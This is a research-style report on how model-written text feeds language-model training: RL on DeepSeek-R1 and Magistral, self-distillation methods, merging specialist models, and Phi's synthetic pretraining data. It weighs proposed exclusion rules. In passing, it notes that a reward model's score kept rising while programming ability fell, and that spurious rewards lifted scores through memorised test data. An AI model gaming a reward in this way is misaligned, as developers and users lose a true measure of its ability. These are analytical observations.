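On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts gave 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from DeepSeek's revised paper. Some accounts give a lower single-attempt figure, such as the 71.0% in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

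R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 steps. Part of the gain therefore comes from the model learning to use more computation on each answer.

Guo and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model. Such solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model seems to need. Similarly, Singh and colleagues had earlier found that PaLM 2-L learned more from its own correct solutions than from human ones. R1-Zero's success is consistent with the idea that human-written solutions are limiting but does not establish it. A direct test would train the same base model on long human-written solutions to the same problems, with the false starts left in.

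### How R1-Zero's text became R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It was also weak at ordinary requests. DeepSeek-R1, the model the company built for general use, went through four further stages, which used the following text:

| Stage | Source of the text used in training |
|---|---|
| Cold-start SFT | a few thousand correct R1-Zero solutions, which people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote |
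| First RL stage | the model in training |
| Second SFT stage | about 600,000 solutions from the first RL stage's model, and about 200,000 other examples |
| Final RL stage | the model in training |

The "cold start" gives the model a readable style before RL begins. Human annotators made some of R1-Zero's reasoning more conversational, a language model imitated their edits on more examples, and people checked the results. Under this report's standard for text that a model drafts and a person edits, most of the cold-start data is model-written.

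For the second SFT stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect the 600,000 reasoning examples. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering. Many of these came from the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model made from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote reasoning for some of them. Mathematics, code, science and logic make up about 94% of the tokens in the whole set, and most of that is reasoning written by the model from the first RL stage.

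People supplied most of the problems for RL, including exam questions, programming contests and bug reports from GitHub. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated tests for some of the coding problems, and DeepSeek checked these tests against solutions already known to be right or wrong. In the final stage, a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 scored the helpfulness of responses to open-ended requests. DeepSeek used such learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training on them, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

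The intermediate scores make it possible to see what each stage added:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1, after final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
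| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

LiveCodeBench uses programming-contest problems, SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in software projects, and Aider Polyglot uses code-editing exercises. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives it open-ended requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

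The first RL stage added 15 points on AIME and 6 on LiveCodeBench. The final RL stage added less than 2 points on either, but 25.5 on AlpacaEval, where the learned rewards applied. The second SFT stage is especially relevant to exclusion rules, because DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 800,000 examples instead of continuing from the model that had been through RL. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, about the same as R1-Zero, without going through RL itself.

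A developer can therefore run RL on one model, then transfer most of the gain in mathematics to a fresh copy of the base model through ordinary training on text the first model generated. Narrow exclusion would allow this second step because it allows any training on a frozen copy's outputs. But someone has to run RL first to produce the text, and lineage exclusion forbids a developer from using the text if it ran the RL itself.

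### RL on a model that already follows instructions

R1-Zero's starting score comes from a base model, which does not reliably answer questions. Mistral's Magistral Medium gives a fairer comparison because Rastogi and colleagues started from the instruction-following version of Mistral Medium 3. They trained it with RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning from an existing reasoning model.

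| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 46.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | 43.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 30.3 |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9 | 47.1 | 18.2 |
| GPQA | 59.6 | 70.8 | 11.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | 4.4 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 |
| IFEval (Mistral's version) | 86.8 | 87.4 | 0.6 |

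GPQA has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from dozens of subjects, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH. The largest gains are in contest mathematics and contest programming, the areas the model trained on. MATH-500 scores had little room to improve, and instruction following barely changed.

The skill also transfers between subjects. In a separate experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model, RL on mathematics alone raised LiveCodeBench from 22.7% to 38.3%, and RL on code alone raised AIME 2024 from 32.2% to 49.7%. RL on mathematics raised AIME to 62.5%, so training on code gave more than half as large a gain. The model probably learns a general habit of working at length and checking results, which it can use in both subjects. Rastogi and colleagues found that each doubling of response length came with about the same increase in reward.

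### Separating RL from learning on another model's reasoning

Many reasoning models first learn from the written reasoning, or "traces", of an existing reasoning model and then go through RL, so their final scores combine the gains from both steps. Rastogi and colleagues separated these gains for Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained one version only on Magistral Medium's traces, another only with RL, and a third with both.

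| Test | SFT on traces | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

Training on the traces helped more with programming, and RL helped more with science questions. The small difference on AIME 2024 means little because the test has only 30 questions. RL after training on the traces added 3.6 to 7.2 points. A developer that already had a larger reasoning model to copy from would lose roughly that much under narrow exclusion. But the traces are also Mistral's own outputs, so lineage exclusion would rule out all three versions.

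In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million solutions generated by a rival's model, DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RL using their hardest problems. RL raised the model's score by more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and about 5 on LiveCodeBench, bringing it level with DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and programming, but its GPQA score fell from 72.9% to 71.0%. Without the fine-tuning, RL had added 43.7 points on AIME 2025 to the same starting model. Training on another developer's traces can therefore replace most of RL's contribution in mathematics, provided that developer has run RL and its outputs are available.

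There is evidence that small models learn to reason better by copying a larger model than through RL. "Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling" describes fine-tuning on a larger model's traces as cheaper and notably more effective at teaching less capable models to reason, and DeepSeek reported the same for its own small models. Rastogi and colleagues present their results with a 24-billion-parameter model as contradicting this. The findings may both be right, because the experiments used different starting models and training systems, and RL has few successes to reinforce when a model rarely succeeds.

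Even the runs without traces used some text from other models. Guo and colleagues say they added no synthetic data when pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base, but some of the web pages they collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They also credit the large amount of mathematics and code in pretraining with making the model's early attempts good enough for RL to select from. R1-Zero shows what RL added to that base, and it would not have been possible in the same form if all text from other models had been excluded.

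### Answer format and weak baselines

RL can raise a benchmark score without improving reasoning. A base model may solve a problem but fail to put the answer where the grading program checks for it, or keep writing after the answer. RL quickly fixes these faults, which raises the score. A better prompt might have raised it as much. *Olmo 3* cites work in which correcting the prompt template improved scores more than RL did.

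Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data, causes a different problem. "Olmo 3" also cites studies in which spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is right, worked as well as true ones because the model had already seen the test during mid-training. Spurious rewards can't teach the model which solutions are correct, but they can raise its score if training makes it more likely to repeat what it has memorized. A convincing experiment would therefore give the starting model a good prompt, include a run with spurious rewards, and use questions the model hasn't seen.

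The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models address the last requirement. Their developers applied RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, with separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. They removed overlaps between the RL questions and the pretraining and mid-training data, and published all of the data so that others can check. But the mid-training data deliberately included machine-written reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages, so "Zero" means only that no fine-tuning came between the base model and RL.

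The weak-baseline objection applies in part to R1-Zero. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero scores 62 points higher than its base model (15.6%), but only 39 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 (39.2%), the chat model made from the same base. The 62 points overstate what a developer would lose without reasoning RL, since nobody would release the base model as the alternative. The 39 points probably understate it, because DeepSeek-V3 had itself benefited from reasoning RL. According to DeepSeek-V3's technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate the model's fine-tuning data for mathematics, code and logic.

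Several results suggest that much of the remaining gain is real. R1-Zero reached 90% to 95% on the easier MATH problems early in training, while its accuracy on the hardest level was still climbing, from about 55% to 90%. A format fault should affect easy and hard problems alike, so R1-Zero must already have been able to format its answers by then. It also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Contamination is unlikely to explain that score, because the olympiad took place after the base model's data ended in July 2024.

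Magistral's starting model, Mistral Medium 3, already followed instructions well. If it had known the answers but sometimes failed to present them properly, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts should have recovered most of the loss. This raised its AIME 2024 score only from 26.8% to 43.4%, still 30 points below a single attempt by Magistral Medium. Format also cannot easily explain why RL on code alone raised the mathematics score by 17.5 points, since that training never rewarded the layout of a mathematical answer.

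Contamination could still have contributed to the gains on AIME. Guo and colleagues removed about six million mathematics texts that shared word sequences with test questions, but they acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases. Even so, the evidence makes it unlikely that format and memorization account for most of gains this large. That explanation is much harder to dismiss for smaller models and gains of a few points.

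### Agentic RL

In the methods described so far, the model writes one response and then receives a reward. In agentic RL, it can use tools such as a search engine or a command line before the reward is given. Given a bug report, it might write a command to run the tests. The environment runs the command and adds the resulting error message to the text the model reads before choosing its next command. At the end, the reward depends on the results of a set of tests.

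The training text then alternates between the model's actions a_1, a_2, … and the environment's replies e_1, e_2, …. Developers usually train only on the actions, so the log-probability of the whole episode becomes

Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | q, a_1, e_1, …, a_{t−1}, e_{t−1}).

The replies influence every later action, but the model does not learn to produce them. Replies written by an ordinary program do not count as machine-generated text here. The actions are still samples from the model being trained, so all three exclusion rules forbid the method. The method is also further from the predictor argument's safe case than RL on mathematics is, because the model's early actions change what it later observes, and training reinforces the changes that lead to success.

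There is less evidence for software tasks than for mathematics. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SWE-RL solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified after GRPO training that rewarded fixes similar to those programmers had actually made. The final score alone is not enough to tell how much RL contributed.

On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's first RL stage raised the score from 39.6% to 44.6%, and its final one raised it from 45.6% to 49.2%. Neither stage was agentic. R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek tested it with a framework that takes the model through a fixed procedure instead of letting it choose its actions. The RL data included only about 8,000 bug-fixing problems, because running the tests for each attempt slowed training. Guo and colleagues give this limited training as the reason for the modest improvement. The gains of 5.0 and 3.6 points are better read as the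 effect of a little RL on software than as an estimate of what agentic RL can add.

R1's gain in code editing depends heavily on the baseline. Its score on Aider Polyglot rose from 6.7% after the cold start to 53.3% at the end, but DeepSeek-V3, whose fine-tuning also drew on an internal R1 model, already scored 49.6%. The largest single rise came from the second SFT stage, which included software engineering examples. Magistral's increase from 28.9% to 47.1% is a cleaner measure of RL's effect because RL was the only training between the two scores.

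Developers have since moved quickly towards agentic training. Lambert describes DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025, as bringing reasoning into tool use, and most of the open models he lists from 2026, such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, are built for long tasks with tools. He leaves open whether agentic training will need fundamentally different methods. Because long tasks make training less stable, some developers have restored the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which many had dropped for mathematics.

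Outsiders can measure what RL adds to such models only if the developer releases the version from just before RL. Lambert notes that Xiaomi's 2025 model MiMo was one of the few open-weight reasoning models to come with clear intermediate versions. Among the 2026 models, he lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super as fully open, with its checkpoints (saved versions of the model), training data and recipes published.

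## What does a model gain by learning from itself as teacher?

In reasoning RL, the training signal is only whether the whole response succeeded. A model often does better when its prompt also contains a worked example, the correct answer or the error message from a failed attempt. In self-distillation, the developer uses the model with this extra information as the teacher and trains the same model to respond that way without the information, so no stronger model is needed.

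### How an informed copy teaches

In context distillation, the developer puts a long set of instructions in the prompt, has the model answer many questions, and fine-tunes it on those answers without the instructions. The informed copy writes the training text, as it does in STaR's rationalization. SFT on a model's own samples, as in rejection sampling, uses no informed copy, so the model can learn only from how the developer samples or filters the text.

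In on-policy self-distillation, the student sees only the question and writes the response. The informed copy writes nothing. At each position it reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. For a question x and extra information c, the loss is

L(θ) = average over y ~ π_θ(·|x) of Σ_t KL(π_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(·|x, c, y_<t)).

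π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and y_<t is the response before position t. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], sums over every possible next token v and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses this loss to train a student that writes without the instructions to match a teacher that reads them.

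*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)" and is then told that n should not be included. Suppose that after "range(1, n" the model, as student, gave "+ 1" a probability of 80% and a closing bracket 20%, and that as teacher, having read the feedback, it gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence at that position is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Where student and teacher agree, the loss is close to zero. GRPO would have given every token of the failed answer the same negative advantage.

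| Method | Writer of the training text | Training target | Narrow exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | the informed copy | the text | allowed with a frozen copy |
| SFT on own samples | the model without extra information | the text, usually filtered | allowed with a frozen copy |
| On-policy self-distillation | the student | the informed copy's probabilities for each token | forbidden |

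Lineage and total exclusion forbid all three. But the safety argument applies more strongly to some of the methods narrow exclusion forbids than to others. Hübotter and colleagues use per-token updates, in which each position's update depends only on the disagreement between teacher and student at that position. A token therefore gets no credit for making later text easier to match, whereas reasoning RL credits tokens for their later effects. In this respect, on-policy self-distillation is closer to ordinary prediction than reasoning RL is, although the model still writes its own training data.

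### Demonstrations and error messages

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations as the extra information and called the method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher's prompt includes an example response to the question and an instruction to write a new one. On a test of choosing the right call to a software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one.

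They also taught the model facts it could not have known, taken from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. SFT on questions and answers about the articles reached 80% accuracy, compared with 89% for SDFT. On questions that depended on the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid, SFT scored 80% and SDFT scored 98%.

SDFT also helps when demonstrations contain answers but no reasoning. Ordinary SFT on medical data of this kind cut the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses only slightly.

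To test whether it mattered that the student wrote the training text, Shenfeld and colleagues had the informed copy write it instead and trained the student on it in two ways. Both worked better than ordinary SFT on the tool task, but not as well as SDFT. Because SDFT generates text during training, it took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long to run. It also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On science questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. It also did not work well for turning a model that does not reason at length into one that does.

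Hübotter and colleagues replaced demonstrations with feedback on the student's own attempts. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), shows the teacher any error messages and, if another attempt in the same group succeeded, that solution. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. The same 131 problems were used for training and scoring, with half of the tests used for feedback and all of them for the score. The comparison with GRPO is fair, but these figures are weak evidence of performance on unseen problems. In separate science and tool-use experiments with held-out questions, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

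After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% with only error messages and test results as feedback, 42.6% with only its own successful solutions, and 48.3% with both. Error messages are especially useful when every attempt fails, because GRPO then provides no training signal. On problems that the starting model almost never solved in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. As with SDFT, weaker models benefit less from SDPO, which did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

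SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues interpret this as more efficient reasoning, and show a GRPO response that repeats the same calculation four times. But a teacher that has seen the answer does not have to explore. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote about 12,000 tokens unaided and 2,000 when shown the solution, with fewer expressions of doubt. It argues that training on the shorter responses makes a model less likely to check for errors. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that two models' AIME 2024 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3% after fine-tuning on 800 of their own correct solutions, generated with expressions of doubt suppressed.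 These falls amount to two and four questions on a 30-question exam, so they are better evidence that performance declined than of how much it declined.

### A gain with no verifier

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) improved models' coding without either the informed copy or the verifier. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, discarded empty answers and one-line stubs, and then fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, and from 18.3% to 33.6% on the benchmark's hard problems. All six models they tried improved, but the three that already reasoned at length gained only 2.1 to 5.3 points.

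This result is consistent with the earlier point that a model learns nothing from its own unfiltered samples, because these samples do not follow the model's ordinary distribution. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a raised temperature, which makes token probabilities more equal, and with truncation, which rules out the least likely tokens. Fine-tuning then teaches the model that altered distribution.

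They think this helps because code contains two kinds of position. At a "lock", only one token is right, but thousands of wrong ones share a little probability. At a "fork", several tokens could each begin a good solution. If a program has 200 locks and a 0.5% chance of error at each, the model has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. Lowering the temperature makes errors at locks less likely, but it also makes the model try the same approach repeatedly at forks.

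Truncation affects locks and forks differently. Suppose sampling keeps only the smallest set of top tokens that holds at least 95% of the probability. At a lock where the right token has 96%, only that token is kept, and its probability rises to 100%. At a fork with four good options at 24% each, all four are kept, and each rises to 25%. A model trained on such samples can use a higher temperature to explore at forks with less risk of choosing a wrong token at locks.

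Changing the original model's temperature while keeping the other recommended sampling settings moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%, though a wider search might raise it more. Another experiment trained the model on samples so random that about 62% contained no extractable code. This still raised the score to 48.1%, provided that truncation was on during testing. Correct solutions in the training data therefore cannot explain most of that gain. The size of the gain does depend on the settings, since the best run in a separate search for good settings reached only 49.7%.

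A verifier still helps. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that gains accumulate over repeated rounds when a strict test of whether each program runs is used to filter the samples. The improvement on new tasks grew roughly in proportion to the share of accepted programs that were correct. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) takes a middle course by having the model check its own candidate solutions and train on the ones it accepts.

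### Does on-policy text protect existing skills?

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If training on the model's own outputs reduces this damage, a rule excluding those outputs would leave a developer's model with fewer of its old skills as well as fewer new ones.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with RL or SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When RL and SFT versions scored similarly on the new task, the RL versions' scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the SFT versions' scores fell considerably. Learning from wrong answers did not explain the difference, since a version of RL that ignored wrong answers forgot as little as GRPO, and a method that trained on wrong answers from an outside model forgot about as much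 as SFT.

On-policy training may cause less forgetting because many different ways of answering can solve a task, and it finds one close to the model's existing behaviour. Removing the wrong answers from a model's output distribution gives the closest distribution, in KL divergence, that always succeeds. Training on outside text pulls the model towards the distribution that text came from, however much it differs from the model's own. The divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

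On this account, the training text needs to be close to what the model would write, but the model doesn't have to write it during training. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused as little forgetting as RL did. In the image experiment, SFT on labels constructed to be as close as possible to the starting model caused even less. A developer that excluded its own outputs could in principle choose human text close to what its model would write, though finding enough of it may be hard. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on reasoning from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma 3 than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The reasoning was a better match for the Qwen3 model, but it came from the same developer, so lineage exclusion would forbid it.

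*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested how fresh a model's own samples must be to limit forgetting, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Models trained with SFT on correct answers drawn once from the starting model still forgot more than models trained with RL, for a similar gain. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Training on a frozen copy's outputs, the loophole in narrow exclusion, would therefore lose some of the protection against forgetting.

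This finding seems to conflict with the idea that closeness to the starting model is what matters, because that model's own correct answers are already as close to it as possible. Overly aggressive training may partly explain the result. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate, meaning smaller parameter updates, reduced forgetting, but their SFT runs then learned less of the new task.

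Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, searched the settings more thoroughly. In one of the SDFT paper's own tests, a lower learning rate and smaller batches cost SFT about 1 point on the new task and saved 9.3 points on old ones. They then chose the settings for both SFT and SDFT by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones:

| New task (Qwen2.5-7B) | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on old tasks | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss on old tasks |
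|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT is competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but not on the bar exam. With a loss of at most 3 points on old tasks, SFT gains 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gains 18.5. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which matters when a developer can't test every setting against every old skill.

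On-policy text is not sufficient protection either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO learned mathematics and science better than GRPO at first, but by the end its mathematics score had fallen from 56.4% to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. A variant that updated the teacher faster collapsed almost to zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which the student copies the teacher's small faults at every token, and the teacher reabsorbs them because its parameters follow the student's.

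The KL explanation is also in doubt, because *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that an RL-trained model kept more of its old skills than an SFT-trained one despite having a larger KL divergence. On-policy text still has a practical advantage despite these objections, but it is smaller than the early comparisons suggested. These comparisons also cover only small models learning narrow tasks.

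### Merging specialists into one model

Forgetting is a serious problem for a developer that wants one model to be good at mathematics, coding, web search and conversation. A common solution in 2026 is to train a separate copy of the model for each area, then combine the copies by on-policy distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers whose reports describe this method. The loss is the same as above, but the teacher is a specialist instead of the informed copy and needs no extra information in its prompt.

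The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) documents the procedure for a model with 250 billion parameters:

1. The developers train twelve specialists with RL. They cover reasoning (mathematics, science and code), work with tools (such as coding and search), and conduct (such as following instructions, safety and declining to answer when unsure).
2. The student writes a response to each prompt, and the training program sends the response to the one specialist responsible for that area.
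3. At every position, training moves the student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary towards the specialist's.

No verifier scores the student's responses. According to the report, adding a reward would be largely redundant because RL has already built it into each specialist's probabilities.

Other developers vary the details. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, and saves computation by using only the probability each assigns to the token the student chose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and work with tools and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Training them separately let the developers evaluate each before combining them. Merging can cause forgetting in areas that no specialist covers. According to "Branch and Consolidate", NVIDIA addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher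 for those areas, which is self-distillation without any extra information.

All three exclusion rules forbid this pipeline, both because RL produces the specialists and because the student writes the text during merging. The developer could replace just the merging step. The specialists could write a fixed set of responses for the student to learn from, which narrow exclusion allows and lineage exclusion forbids. Or the developer could average the specialists' parameters, which involves no text and breaks none of the rules. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text matched the on-policy version and averaging recovered most of the gains. However, "Branch and Consolidate" calls the benefits of averaging less reliable for large language models.

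## What does model-written text add to pretraining?

Rejection sampling, reasoning RL and self-distillation all start from a finished base model, but developers also use model-written text in pretraining. A model either writes new documents, such as textbook chapters, on topics the developer supplies (generation) or rewrites existing pages in another style or format (rephrasing). Either method can raise benchmark scores by several points. But nearly all the published experiments use text from another developer's model, so they measure the value of synthetic text in general, not the value of a model's own outputs.

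### How developers make a synthetic corpus

The hard part of generating training text is making it varied. A model prompted a thousand times for a chapter on Python will write much the same chapter each time, because it tends to produce the most probable continuation. The developer therefore has to vary the prompt. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write Python textbooks for different topics and readerships. For a companion set of exercises, it constrained the function names. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) drew random keywords from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and had a model write textbook chapters around them, with definitions, examples and exercises.

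A small model can do the rephrasing because the original page supplies both the facts and the variety. Kang and colleagues used one prompt to get clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia and another to get a question-and-answer conversation. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example of the question format, in which a sentence about the military origin of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer.

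A model can change the facts when it rewrites a page. When Yu and Xiong prompted a 1-billion-parameter model to reformat pages, only 34.8% of its outputs were faithful to the source. After they trained it with RL that rewarded faithfulness, 96.1% of its outputs were faithful.

Large pipelines combine both methods with filters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset built for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The researchers selected educational web pages, cut them into passages, and scored each passage for its factual and reasoning content. A model then turned the passages into exercises or discussions, critiqued its drafts, and revised them.

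Abdin and colleagues also collected questions from websites and sampled several answers to each. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if none did. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. For code, a model wrote an instruction to fit an existing program, then wrote a new program from that instruction. They kept the pair only if the new program closely matched the original.

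There are two proposed reasons why model-written text might teach a model more than the human text it is based on. First, a person may work out a problem elsewhere and open the written solution with the final answer, so a model in pretraining has to predict the answer before it has read any of the reasoning. A model-written solution avoids this problem because the model produced each token from the ones before it. Second, if a fact appears only in forum posts, the model learns to predict it in forum posts and may not produce it in a chat. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chat answer makes it easier to retrieve there.

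### Phi from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known models pretrained partly on generated text. The first, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote Python. Gunasekar and colleagues pretrained it on 6 billion tokens of human-written code and less than 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. It scored 50.6% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, slightly above the 47% reported for GPT-3.5.

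The synthetic textbooks explain only a small part of this. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered human code scored 12.2%. Filtering the code for educational value raised the score to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, so better selection of human text added more than twice as much as the textbooks did. GPT-4 labelled the examples used to build the filter, but no exclusion rule forbids filtering. The exercises added far more, taking the full-size model from 29% to 50.6%. They have the same form as HumanEval's tasks, in which a model completes a function from its description, so some of this gain may come from practice with the format.

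*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) made a more direct comparison, using three models. The researchers chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on common sense and general knowledge. They trained phi-1's successor, phi-1.5, on this text and phi-1's data, so the only human-written text in its training data was filtered code. They trained a second model on only filtered web text and code, and a third on a mixture of the synthetic and human-written data.

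| Test | Web text and code only | phi-1.5 (mostly synthetic) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic, solved by writing code) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

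The synthetic text helped greatly on reasoning and science questions but not on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say arguably depends more on memorized knowledge. The model trained on the mixture did best on every test shown, but it also trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5.

Microsoft's *Phi-2* announcement describes another mixture with purpose-made synthetic datasets. For phi-3, Microsoft divided pretraining into a long first phase of mostly filtered web text and a second phase of mostly synthetic text. Synthetic text then became the largest component of phi-4's pretraining, which covered about 10 trillion tokens:

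| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

At least 55% of the tokens used to train the model were therefore machine-generated. Abdin and colleagues repeated the synthetic text so often because doing so had improved MMLU scores in a smaller experiment. With the total number of tokens fixed, 12 passes over the synthetic text gave better scores than 4 passes and more fresh web pages.

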